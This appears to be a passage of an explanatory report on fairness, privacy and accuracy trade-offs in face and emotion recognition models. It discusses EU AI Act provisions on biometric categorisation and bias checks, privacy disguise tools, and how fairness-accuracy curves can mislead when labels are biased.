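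Wei and colleagues' separate check of FairFace on generated faces was probably too easy. They asked the generators for faces with stated traits, such as a young Asian woman, and compared FairFace's labels with those traits. Generators given explicit requests are likely to draw unmistakable examples. The audit's prompts left gender, race and age open, and some of the resulting faces may be harder to classify.

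The attractiveness labels are less reliable. The four-model ensemble was 82.1 per cent accurate on AHEAD, but it misclassified 22.7 per cent of women's faces and 9.3 per cent of men's. It also misclassified 24 per cent of middle-aged faces and 8 per cent of young ones, but its error rates did not differ significantly by race. Among faces that people had rated medium, it labelled 56 of 257 women "high" but only 4 of 304 men.

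To limit the effect of the ensemble's errors, Wei and colleagues compared each group under an emotional prompt with the same group under a neutral prompt. This cancels any error that is the same for every expression. But if the ensemble misjudges angry women more often than calm ones, the extra misjudgements will look like a real change.

Errors and real changes in one trait can also affect the results for another. When the prompt changed to "angry", the share of faces that the ensemble rated low in attractiveness rose by 13.9 points, and the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5 to 53.8 per cent. Even with neutral expressions, the ensemble rated 18.1 per cent of middle-aged faces low, compared with 2.4 per cent of young ones. The shift in age alone would therefore raise the low-rated share by about 7 points, roughly half of the increase. This estimate depends on FairFace's age labels and on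 the ensemble's ratings of middle-aged faces, the age group it gets wrong most often.

Choosing the most accurate labelling model doesn't guarantee even errors. Among the seven expression models that Hosseini and colleagues tested, ResNet and XceptionNet, two older image networks, were the least biased. ViT and CLIP, which use the newer transformer design, were the most biased, although they were often at least as accurate.

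### Profiling, and what EU law bans

A tool that labels generated faces can just as easily label photographs of job applicants. Hosseini and colleagues list surveillance and mental-health monitoring among the uses of expression recognition. The European Union's AI Act has banned some of these uses since 2 February 2025.

One provision, Article 5(1)(g), covers biometric categorization, which means sorting people into groups by data about their bodies or behaviour, such as their faces or voices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if five conditions hold together:

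- Someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system does biometric categorization as the Act defines it.
- It sorts individual people, not a crowd as a whole.
- It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
- It infers someone's race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophical convictions, sexual orientation or sex life.

Sex and age are not on the list. According to European Commission guidelines summarized by the Forum, skin and eye colour are not on it either, although a system that claims to infer race from a voice would break the law. A separate provision, reproduced in *Article 5* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

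The ban on categorization also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The guidelines give the example of labelling data so that a recruitment algorithm doesn't disadvantage some ethnic groups. Someone may therefore use FairFace's race head to label such a dataset and check it for bias, but not to sort individual applicants by race.

This emphasis on purpose leaves a gap for shared encoders. The attacks by Song and Shmatikov showed that an encoder can reveal race even when nobody trained it to. The ban covers systems meant to infer the listed traits, so it probably would not cover the encoder alone, but it would apply to someone who added a race head and used it on individuals. The Forum raises a related concern about systems that avoid explicitly inferring a sensitive trait but allow similar results. Sorting people by skin colour is a likely example.

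Systems outside the ban may still be "high-risk", which brings duties such as checking training data for bias. The Act's high-risk list includes biometric categorization and emotion recognition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, applies the rules for that list from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their designs later change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches an emotion-recognition product before December 2027, sells it only to private customers and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid those duties indefinitely.

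### Disguises that work better for some people

People can try to protect their privacy by altering their photographs before posting them. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues tested seven ways of doing this, from pixelation to networks that replace the face with a generated one. They scored each method on image quality, how well it resisted re-identification, and whether it preserved traits such as expression. DeepPrivacy2, which generates a new face, did well on all three. Fawkes, which makes tiny changes meant to mislead recognition software, did poorly even at strong settings.

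Some methods failed to produce a disguised image for many photographs, most often those of Asian women and Black men. These methods first have to find the face, and the face detector sometimes missed it. A person whose face the detector misses gets no protection, though another detector or a human viewer may easily see them.

In the experiments, bias was usually high for Black men in both face recognition and disguise, so groups that recognition serves badly aren't necessarily easier to hide. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which minority groups needed larger, more visible changes to their photographs to get the same protection as the majority. Their own results depended more on the choice of disguise and recognition software than on the test photographs, although one dataset with low-quality images gave inconsistent results.

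They warn about bias and privacy because activists and survivors of abuse may depend on these tools. A gap in protection could expose them to surveillance or harassment, which is much worse than an unflattering label. Such a gap also shows that a privacy tool can itself be unfair.

### Consent to one use and not another

The four datasets that Hosseini and colleagues studied contain "in-the-wild" photographs, which are everyday pictures instead of studio portraits. Most people in such pictures didn't pose for a study of emotion. The labelling exemption applies only to lawfully acquired datasets, but data-protection law sometimes allows processing without consent, so lawful acquisition doesn't guarantee that the people pictured consented.

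Consent is also harder to define for a multi-task model. Adding a head lets a company use the same photograph for something new, so a person who agreed to unlock a phone with their face may find that the model also estimates their age and mood. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, partly addresses this by giving extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's data-protection authorities say an inference about such a trait may itself be special-category data. The EU's highest court has taken a similar view of processing that can reveal such information. If a model like U-Fair guesses from someone's voice that they are depressed, the guess could therefore need as much protection as a medical record, whatever the person agreed to when they were recorded.

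An EU proposal would let organizations develop and operate AI with personal data without first obtaining consent, according to Kitson (2026) in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64 per cent opposed it. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, reports that on 21 October 2026 EU member states agreed their position on a wider data bill, and describes that position as allowing more AI training on personal data with less data protection. The consent proposal was not yet law in late November.

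### Fairness checks need the data that privacy would withhold

An auditor can't calculate a gap between ethnic groups without knowing, or guessing, people's ethnicity. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the dispute over whether companies should be allowed to use such data. The main argument in favour is that organizations otherwise have difficulty finding and correcting discrimination. Opponents reply that merely storing sensitive data threatens privacy and can lead to more discrimination, and that companies could abuse an exception. They add that the technical methods are immature, so having the data doesn't guarantee a fair system.

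The last objection has some merit because fairness methods often worsen fairness for a second attribute or level down. But it applies more strongly to correcting bias than to detecting it, since measuring a gap between large groups is simple once the data are available.

The 2026 amendment settles the question in favour of a narrow exception. Its new Article 4a replaces an older provision that covered only companies providing high-risk systems. It extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and models and to deployers, the organizations that use them. It applies to bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. Processing the data must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions must hold:

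- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organization uses state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization (replacing names and other direct identifiers).
- Only authorized people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
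- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The exception matters less for sex and age than for race, religion, health and sexual orientation, because the GDPR does not treat sex and age as special categories. Most of the experiments in earlier sections used sex as the sensitive attribute, so a European company could often repeat them without Article 4a, though ordinary data-protection rules would still apply.

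Some of the conditions are hard to reconcile with experimental findings. Deleting the records doesn't remove what a model has memorized about them, so the people whom Chang and Shokri's fairness constraint made easier to identify would remain exposed. Deletion also makes it harder to check later whether a gap has returned. Audits of small subgroups need many records, so a company checking results for older Black women will have to justify holding more sensitive data than one that checks race alone.

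The exception also allows bias checks but doesn't require them in most cases. The paragraph on other systems and deployers states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for it, but this duty doesn't apply to biometric and emotion systems until December 2027.

### Improving fairness without seeing the attribute

The simplest way around the problem is to guess the attribute with a tool such as FairFace, but guessing tends to understate gaps, as in the lender's case. Another way is to learn fairness on tasks that have demographic labels and transfer it to new ones, as in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*. This depends on the new task resembling the old ones. A representation that hides sex well enough for predicting smiles might not hide it well enough for predicting income.

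Kamalaruban and colleagues let a separate party hold the sensitive attribute. A developer has photographs labelled for the main task, and a compliance officer has similar photographs labelled with an attribute such as sex. Both start from the same pretrained image model, which has 86 million parameters, and leave it unchanged. Each trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the model's behaviour. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents each large adjustment as the product of two thin matrices. A 768-by-768 block contains 589,824 numbers, but a rank-8 adapter would need only 12,288 to adjust it. The two parties exchange adapters and keep their data and prediction heads to themselves.

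They tested three ways of using the officer's adapter:

- In sensitive unlearning, the officer trains an adapter to predict sex. The developer subtracts a scaled copy of it from the model and then trains on the main task.
- In adversarial training, the parties take turns. The officer's adapter learns to make sex hard to predict, and the developer's adapter learns the main task on top of it.
- With an orthogonality loss, the officer again trains an adapter to predict sex, and the developer adds a penalty meant to keep the main-task adapter from overlapping with it.

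Kamalaruban and colleagues report that, on CelebA and UTKFace, the orthogonality loss consistently reduced bias while maintaining or improving accuracy and similar scores. Adversarial training narrowed the demographic-parity and false-positive-rate gaps in some cases, and unlearning gave no clear benefit. They tested only yes-or-no tasks with one yes-or-no attribute, and a model with several heads and several attributes would be a much harder case.

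The published formula for the orthogonality loss doesn't match its description. For two adapters to be unrelated, the product of their matrices should be close to zero, but the printed penalty is smallest when the product equals the identity matrix. Anyone who implemented it as printed could therefore push the main-task adapter towards the one that predicts sex, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The formula is probably a misprint, since the paper uses a similar and correct one to keep each adapter well scaled.

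Exchanging adapters protects the officer's records better than it protects the attribute. A developer who receives an adapter trained to predict sex has most of a sex classifier and needs only a few labelled photographs to finish it. This hardly matters for sex, because FairFace already predicts it, but it could matter a great deal for a less visible trait, such as a health condition. The adapter might also reveal which photographs the officer used, as other trained models do. So it isn't clear that the exchange would satisfy Article 4a's condition that no other party can access the sensitive data.

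Some methods, such as the self-supervised training described earlier, reduce the need for sensitive data by training without demographic labels. But the researchers who tested that method still needed a test set with group labels to show that it had worked, and a company would need one to find out whether the method helped its own customers.

These methods could also narrow what the law allows. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data only when other data won't suffice, so as the alternatives improve, companies will find it harder to argue that they need sensitive data.

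### When a warning changes something

Some of the warnings by Wei and colleagues changed their study. They merged some racial categories because FairFace struggled with them. Because the attractiveness models had uneven errors, they described their comparisons by gender and age as "indicative rather than definitive". They also left people over 60 out of one comparison because the generators produced too few images of them. They warned about treating gender as binary but still did so, since FairFace offers no other option.

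Other authors made their warnings easier to act on. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues released their testing software publicly, so the makers of a new disguise tool can check whether it protects everyone. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers audit image generators for combinations of traits before release, because checking one trait at a time can miss the shortage of young Black women. Of the people drawn by a generator called FLUX, 36 per cent were women and 8.8 per cent were Black, but only 1.9 per cent were young Black women.

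Warnings from regulators may have had more effect. The National Law Review reports that on 20 January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the proposal that became the AI Act amendment. They recommended that organizations process sensitive data for bias checks only when strictly necessary, within clear limits and with strong safeguards. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal commentary, describes the later political agreement as reinstating the "strict necessity" standard. The final text includes that standard, though the opinion may not have been the only reason. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

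## Who should choose the point on the curve, and when does the curve mislead?

The EU's rules on bias checks let companies measure a gap but don't specify how wide a gap is acceptable, or how much accuracy or privacy a developer should give up to narrow it. A trade-off curve doesn't determine this either, because it shows which models are possible but not which one to use. Researchers have suggested letting stakeholders pick from a set of trained models, having regulators fine developers who exceed set limits, or settling the moral question before looking at any curve.

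### Letting stakeholders pick

*FAIRPLAI* treats "fair enough" and "private enough" as human judgements. Stakeholders, such as policymakers or an organization's managers, describe their priorities in words from a fixed list, and the software converts the words into limits. "Strict" fairness means a gap of at most 3 points, "moderate" 5 and "lenient" 10. "Very strong" privacy means an ε of 0.1 to 0.5, "strong" goes up to 1 and "moderate" up to 3. The software discards models outside the limits and offers the most accurate of the rest. It also stores the limits and the reasons for the final choice so an auditor can check them.

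Whoever wrote that list has already made part of the choice. At ε = 3, someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Alice's record was in the data could become 95 per cent sure of it, and many people wouldn't call that moderate privacy.

In tests at ε = 1, the chosen models met their accuracy and fairness targets on three of five public datasets. The reported accuracies are inconsistent, though. One table gives the model chosen for the Adult census data an accuracy of 82 per cent, but a chart of private models on the same data shows none above 68 per cent, even at ε = 10. In a test of whether people understood the settings, participants matched a setting to the right plain-language explanation 91 per cent of the time, but they didn't have to choose a model. Studies with regulators and affected communities are still to come.

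Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, give another reason to show people many models: people may not know what they prefer until they see results. The team trained a hypernetwork that can produce a classifier for any balance between overall accuracy and equal accuracy across two groups. It worked with three kinds of neural network on two datasets, but they didn't test it on users either. It is plausible that people learn their preferences from a curve, but neither paper provides evidence that they do.

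Showing people a set of models also leaves open whose choice counts. A bank manager and the applicants the bank refuses would probably pick different points on the curve.

### Fining developers who exceed a limit

Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treat the choice as a contest between people with different goals. They simulated a developer who wants accuracy and two regulators, one who limits the demographic-parity gap and one who limits ε. A developer who exceeds a limit pays a fine proportional to the excess, which the simulation converts into an equivalent loss of accuracy. At the settings they favour for UTKFace, each point of gap above the limit counts as a loss of 0.9 points of accuracy, and each unit of ε above the limit counts as a loss of 1.5 points. A developer who could gain 2 points of accuracy from one more unit of ε would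 therefore break the limit and pay the fine.

Without fines, the simulated developer started with a model that met the fairness and privacy limits and ended with one that broke at least one of them. This happened in all four games, which used three face datasets and one of handwritten digits. Fines that are too high might make a developer abandon the product, so the regulators started low and raised them. Tripling the initial fines stopped the fairness violations, and a further increase in the privacy fine stopped the last privacy violation.

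The results also depended on who moved first. When the developer chose a model before the regulators announced their limits, accuracy and coverage (the share of people who get an answer) were each about 5 points higher. The gap was only 2 points wider, but ε was higher by 4. That multiplies the maximum change in an attacker's odds by e⁴, or about 55, so most of the harm from the developer moving first fell on the people in the training data.

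These players were formulas, and real companies and regulators may behave differently. The simulation also takes the regulators' limits as given, so it covers how to enforce a choice but not how to make one. Yaghini and colleagues show that regulators don't need the developer's data. In one game the regulators used FairFace photographs and the developer used UTKFace, and the developer's model still generally met the limits. They also found that different tasks have different fronts, so limits based on age estimation could be too strict or too loose for gender estimation. A model that predicts both might therefore need separate limits for each.

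### Settling the moral question first

Baumann (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that each measure of fairness contains a moral judgement, which people should make openly before they optimize anything. The thesis divides this judgement into four parts: what the decision does for or to a person, which groups to compare, which differences between people justify unequal results, and what a just distribution looks like. Equality is one possible answer to the last part, and another is to do as much as possible for the worst-off group.

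Baumann applied this approach to insurance in a thesis and concluded that neither demographic parity nor equalized odds is appropriate for setting premiums. Baumann instead defends sufficiency, which requires that a prediction mean the same thing for every group. Young drivers may pay more than older ones if they cause more accidents, but a young and an older driver with the same predicted risk should cost the insurer the same on average. Baumann used this measure to audit insurance products in Switzerland. On this view, an insurer that plotted error against the demographic-parity gap would be choosing from the wrong curve.

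The thesis also covers a simulation of online advertising in which one group costs more to reach than another. Enforcing fairness often led to levelling down, but not when the platform bore the cost instead of its users. An accuracy-fairness curve wouldn't show which of them bore it.

Moral arguments can justify a choice of measure, but they rarely yield a number. Baumann's reasoning rules out demographic parity for insurance but sets no limit on how far a real product may depart from sufficiency. A developer could combine the three proposals, though nobody has tested this, by choosing the measure through moral argument, letting the people who bear the harms pick a point on the curve, and relying on a regulator to enforce it.

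### What the best decision rules have in common

For yes-or-no decisions, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that models on the Pareto front compare each person's probability of a good outcome with a cut-off, which can differ between groups. This holds whether developers change the data, the training or the finished model's decisions. Earlier proofs covered only particular fairness measures, and most covered only complete equality.

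The front's location depends on how the probabilities are distributed within each group and on how much each kind of decision is worth to the decision-maker and to the people affected. An auditor can therefore estimate the front by trying many pairs of cut-offs on the output of a good probability model. The distributions alone are enough, and they are easier to estimate than each person's probability. The result covers only one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, which has two.

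Different cut-offs raise a moral problem. If a lender approves people in group A whose chance of repaying is above 55 per cent and people in group B whose chance is above 45 per cent, two applicants with the same 50 per cent chance get different decisions because of their groups. Some people would call that discrimination, and others a fair correction for past disadvantage.

A developer can end up with such a rule without knowing it. Wilms and Heitz used the Adult data to examine an existing training method that had no access to people's sex. A model with a gap of 5 points applied roughly the cut-offs for men and women that the theory recommends, evidently because the other census columns revealed enough about sex. This is a single example, though they expect other methods that search for the front to behave similarly.

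The law may treat these two cases differently. An explicit cut-off for each sex looks like direct discrimination, while a black-box model that is not given anyone's sex looks neutral, even if it makes nearly the same decisions. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination can be maintained in such cases, and leave the question to further research.

They also suggest using the front in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether the decision-maker could have met its goal with less inequality. A model far from the front could be made fairer without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing fairness. But the front includes rules that use group membership, which the law may forbid, so distance from the front alone wouldn't prove that a lawful alternative existed.

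### When the best rule refuses the best candidates

Under demographic parity, the best rule refuses the least promising people in each group, because every refusal lowers the approval rate by the same amount. Other fairness measures can reverse this. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves patients who have a disease but has severe side effects for those who don't. Treating a sick patient counts as a benefit of 1 to the patient, and treating a healthy one as a harm of 1. The hospital gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness goal it would treat everyone whose probability of being sick is above a third.

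Suppose the patients in one group benefit more on average, and the hospital has to narrow the difference. It can do part of this by treating fewer of the people in the worse-off group who are probably healthy. The rest comes from making the better-off group worse off. At first, the least harmful way to do that is to treat more of its healthy members, who mostly get side effects. Once the hospital treats everyone in that group, it can lower the average further only by refusing people who would probably benefit.

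The hospital then loses least per unit of benefit removed from the group by refusing the people most likely to be sick. Refusing someone with a 90 per cent probability of being sick removes 0.8 units of benefit from the group, and the hospital loses 0.85, or about 1.06 per unit. Refusing someone with a 60 per cent probability removes only 0.2 units, and the hospital loses 0.4, or 2 per unit. The best rule by this calculation therefore treats the people in this group who probably don't need treatment and turns away those who probably do.

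In Wilms and Heitz's synthetic example, such rules made up most of the front, including every point with a difference in average benefit below 0.18. Baumann's thesis found similar upper cut-offs for a measure that requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group. A plot of the hospital's gains against the gap would show only that the model is efficient. To find the problem, a developer has to check whom the model accepts at each probability level.

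### When the labels are biased

The curve can mislead when the labels used to measure accuracy are wrong. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups are competent, but past managers marked ten of the competent people in group B as unsuitable. A model that selects exactly the competent applicants has no demographic-parity gap but scores only 95 per cent against the records. A model that copies the records scores 100 per cent with a 10-point gap. The curve then shows accuracy falling by 5 points when the gap is closed, although the model with no gap judges every applicant's competence correctly.

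Cooper and Abrams (2021) make this objection to the whole field in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. They argue that if the labels contain past unfairness, the supposed trade-off is between fairness and unfairness, which is tautological. Baumann cites a healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, and so selected too few Black patients for extra care. On a curve that treated costs as the correct labels, selecting more Black patients would look like a loss of accuracy.

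One of Gupta and colleagues' datasets has a similar problem. Annotators marked 96 per cent of the tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 75 per cent of those in standard American English. An ordinary model agreed with the labels 84.5 per cent of the time on the first group and 90.4 per cent on the second. Flagging every tweet in African American English would raise agreement on that group to about 96 per cent, so a developer could bring the two accuracies closer together by suppressing more of those tweets. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that any annotation bias limits their results.

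Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, tried to repair the data. They assume that true, unbiased labels exist and that a biased labeller who otherwise meant to be accurate changed some of them. Their method weights the training examples so that training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones. The correction depends on how well their assumption describes the real labeller.

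The objection is hard to test because clean labels are rare. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports that Wick and colleagues simulated fair labels and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used real labels, from data on 856 pupils that included both people's guesses about how each pupil would do at school and the pupils' actual results. It trained models on the guesses, with ten fairness methods, and scored them on the results, so a prediction that differed from a biased guess counted as a mistake only if it also differed from the pupil's actual result. The dataset is small, and the actual results may contain some bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) cites controlled experiments, some with both biased and unbiased labels and some with simulated data, as confirming that the trade-off is false when the data are biased.

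Fairness and accuracy can conflict even when the labels are unbiased. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* also cites a proof by Menon and Williamson that a model can be perfectly accurate and perfectly fair only if the true answer is unrelated to the sensitive attribute. The lender in the first section predicted every repayment correctly from unbiased labels and still had a 20-point demographic-parity gap.

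It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether they are biased. In the hiring example, the records would look the same if only 40 people in group B were competent, and in that case the model that copied them would be the right one. Deciding between these explanations takes outside evidence, such as how the rejected applicants did in other jobs. *How to be fair?* also warns that blindly improving a fairness measure may not lead to an ethical result.

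Some fairness measures, such as equalized odds, use the same labels as accuracy, so biased labels make both axes of the plot wrong. In Baumann's experiments with synthetic data, adjusting a finished model's decisions corrected many kinds of bias but worked poorly when the target label was mismeasured.

### Where fairness cost almost nothing

Some researchers have found little or no trade-off in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied how to allocate scarce help in several policy areas. Making the models fairer reduced accuracy only negligibly, whatever the amount of help available or the relative size of the protected groups. Baumann's thesis describes a later project with a model that predicts which people facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are likely to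 become homeless. The model did at least 20 per cent better than simpler ways of setting priorities, and it was fair across race and gender. Rodolfa and Ghani also worked on that project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The largest test, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), uses 26 million home sales from 2,844 US counties to study property tax. In the study, a fair tax takes the same share of every home's value. In practice, owners of cheap homes pay a larger share, mainly because assessors have little data and their estimates drift towards the local average. An assessor might value a $100,000 home at $200,000 and a $500,000 home at $400,000. At a tax rate of 1 per cent, the first owner pays 2 per cent of the home's real value and the second pays 0.8 per cent. Better data would correct both errors and make the tax fairer.

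Smith and colleagues trained simulated assessment models for each county and tested them on the most recent year of sales. Adding more information about the properties usually improved accuracy, and in more than 99 per cent of those cases fairness improved too. They estimate that public census data about neighbourhoods would improve both in hundreds of counties.

These gains are possible because current assessments are far below the Pareto front. In a 2019 survey, only 16 per cent of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Nearer the front, accuracy and fairness can still conflict. Smith and colleagues show that a more accurate model can make the tax less fair if its estimates vary much less from home to home than the old ones did.

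Fairness and accuracy are also unusually easy to improve together in property tax assessment, because an assessor who valued every home correctly would produce a perfectly fair tax. A lender who predicted every default correctly could still have a wide demographic-parity gap. The study is therefore strong evidence that developers should look for better data before they give up accuracy for fairness, but weak evidence about what happens under demographic parity. Like the other tests of the objection, it measured accuracy and fairness but not privacy.

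### One curve for tasks with different users

A curve that averages over a multi-task model's tasks counts mistakes on every task equally, even when they harm different people. Suppose a bank uses one model to assess loan applications and to block suspicious card payments. Model X misjudges 10 per cent of loans and 4 per cent of payments, while Model Y misjudges 12 per cent of loans and 2 per cent of payments. Both have an average error of 7 per cent, so an averaged plot shows them as equally accurate.

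Suppose a wrong loan decision costs someone €500 and a wrong payment decision €50. With 1,000 loan applicants and 1,000 card payments, the mistakes cost €52,000 under X and €61,000 under Y, so X is better. With 100,000 card payments, they cost €250,000 under X and €160,000 under Y, so Y is better. The total doesn't settle the choice, because Y makes 20 more mistakes about loan applicants in exchange for fewer mistakes on card payments, and the applicants may not agree to that.

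Tasks also differ in how reliable their labels are. In the face model, a 2-point drop in accuracy on "Smiling" probably means 2 points more mistakes, while the same drop on "Attractive" may only mean that the model disagrees more often with the annotators' taste. Average accuracy counts both drops equally.

A fairer procedure would draw a separate curve for each task, using a measure of fairness that suits the task, and ask that task's users which point they prefer. Extending FAIRPLAI this way would require recording a separate fairness measure, gap limit and accuracy target for each task.

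The privacy budget is harder to divide, because training with differential privacy gives the shared encoder a single ε for all its tasks. If the developer raises ε to make the age head more accurate, everyone in the training data loses some protection, including people whose photographs were labeled only for smiling. They should have a say in that choice too, even if they never use the model.
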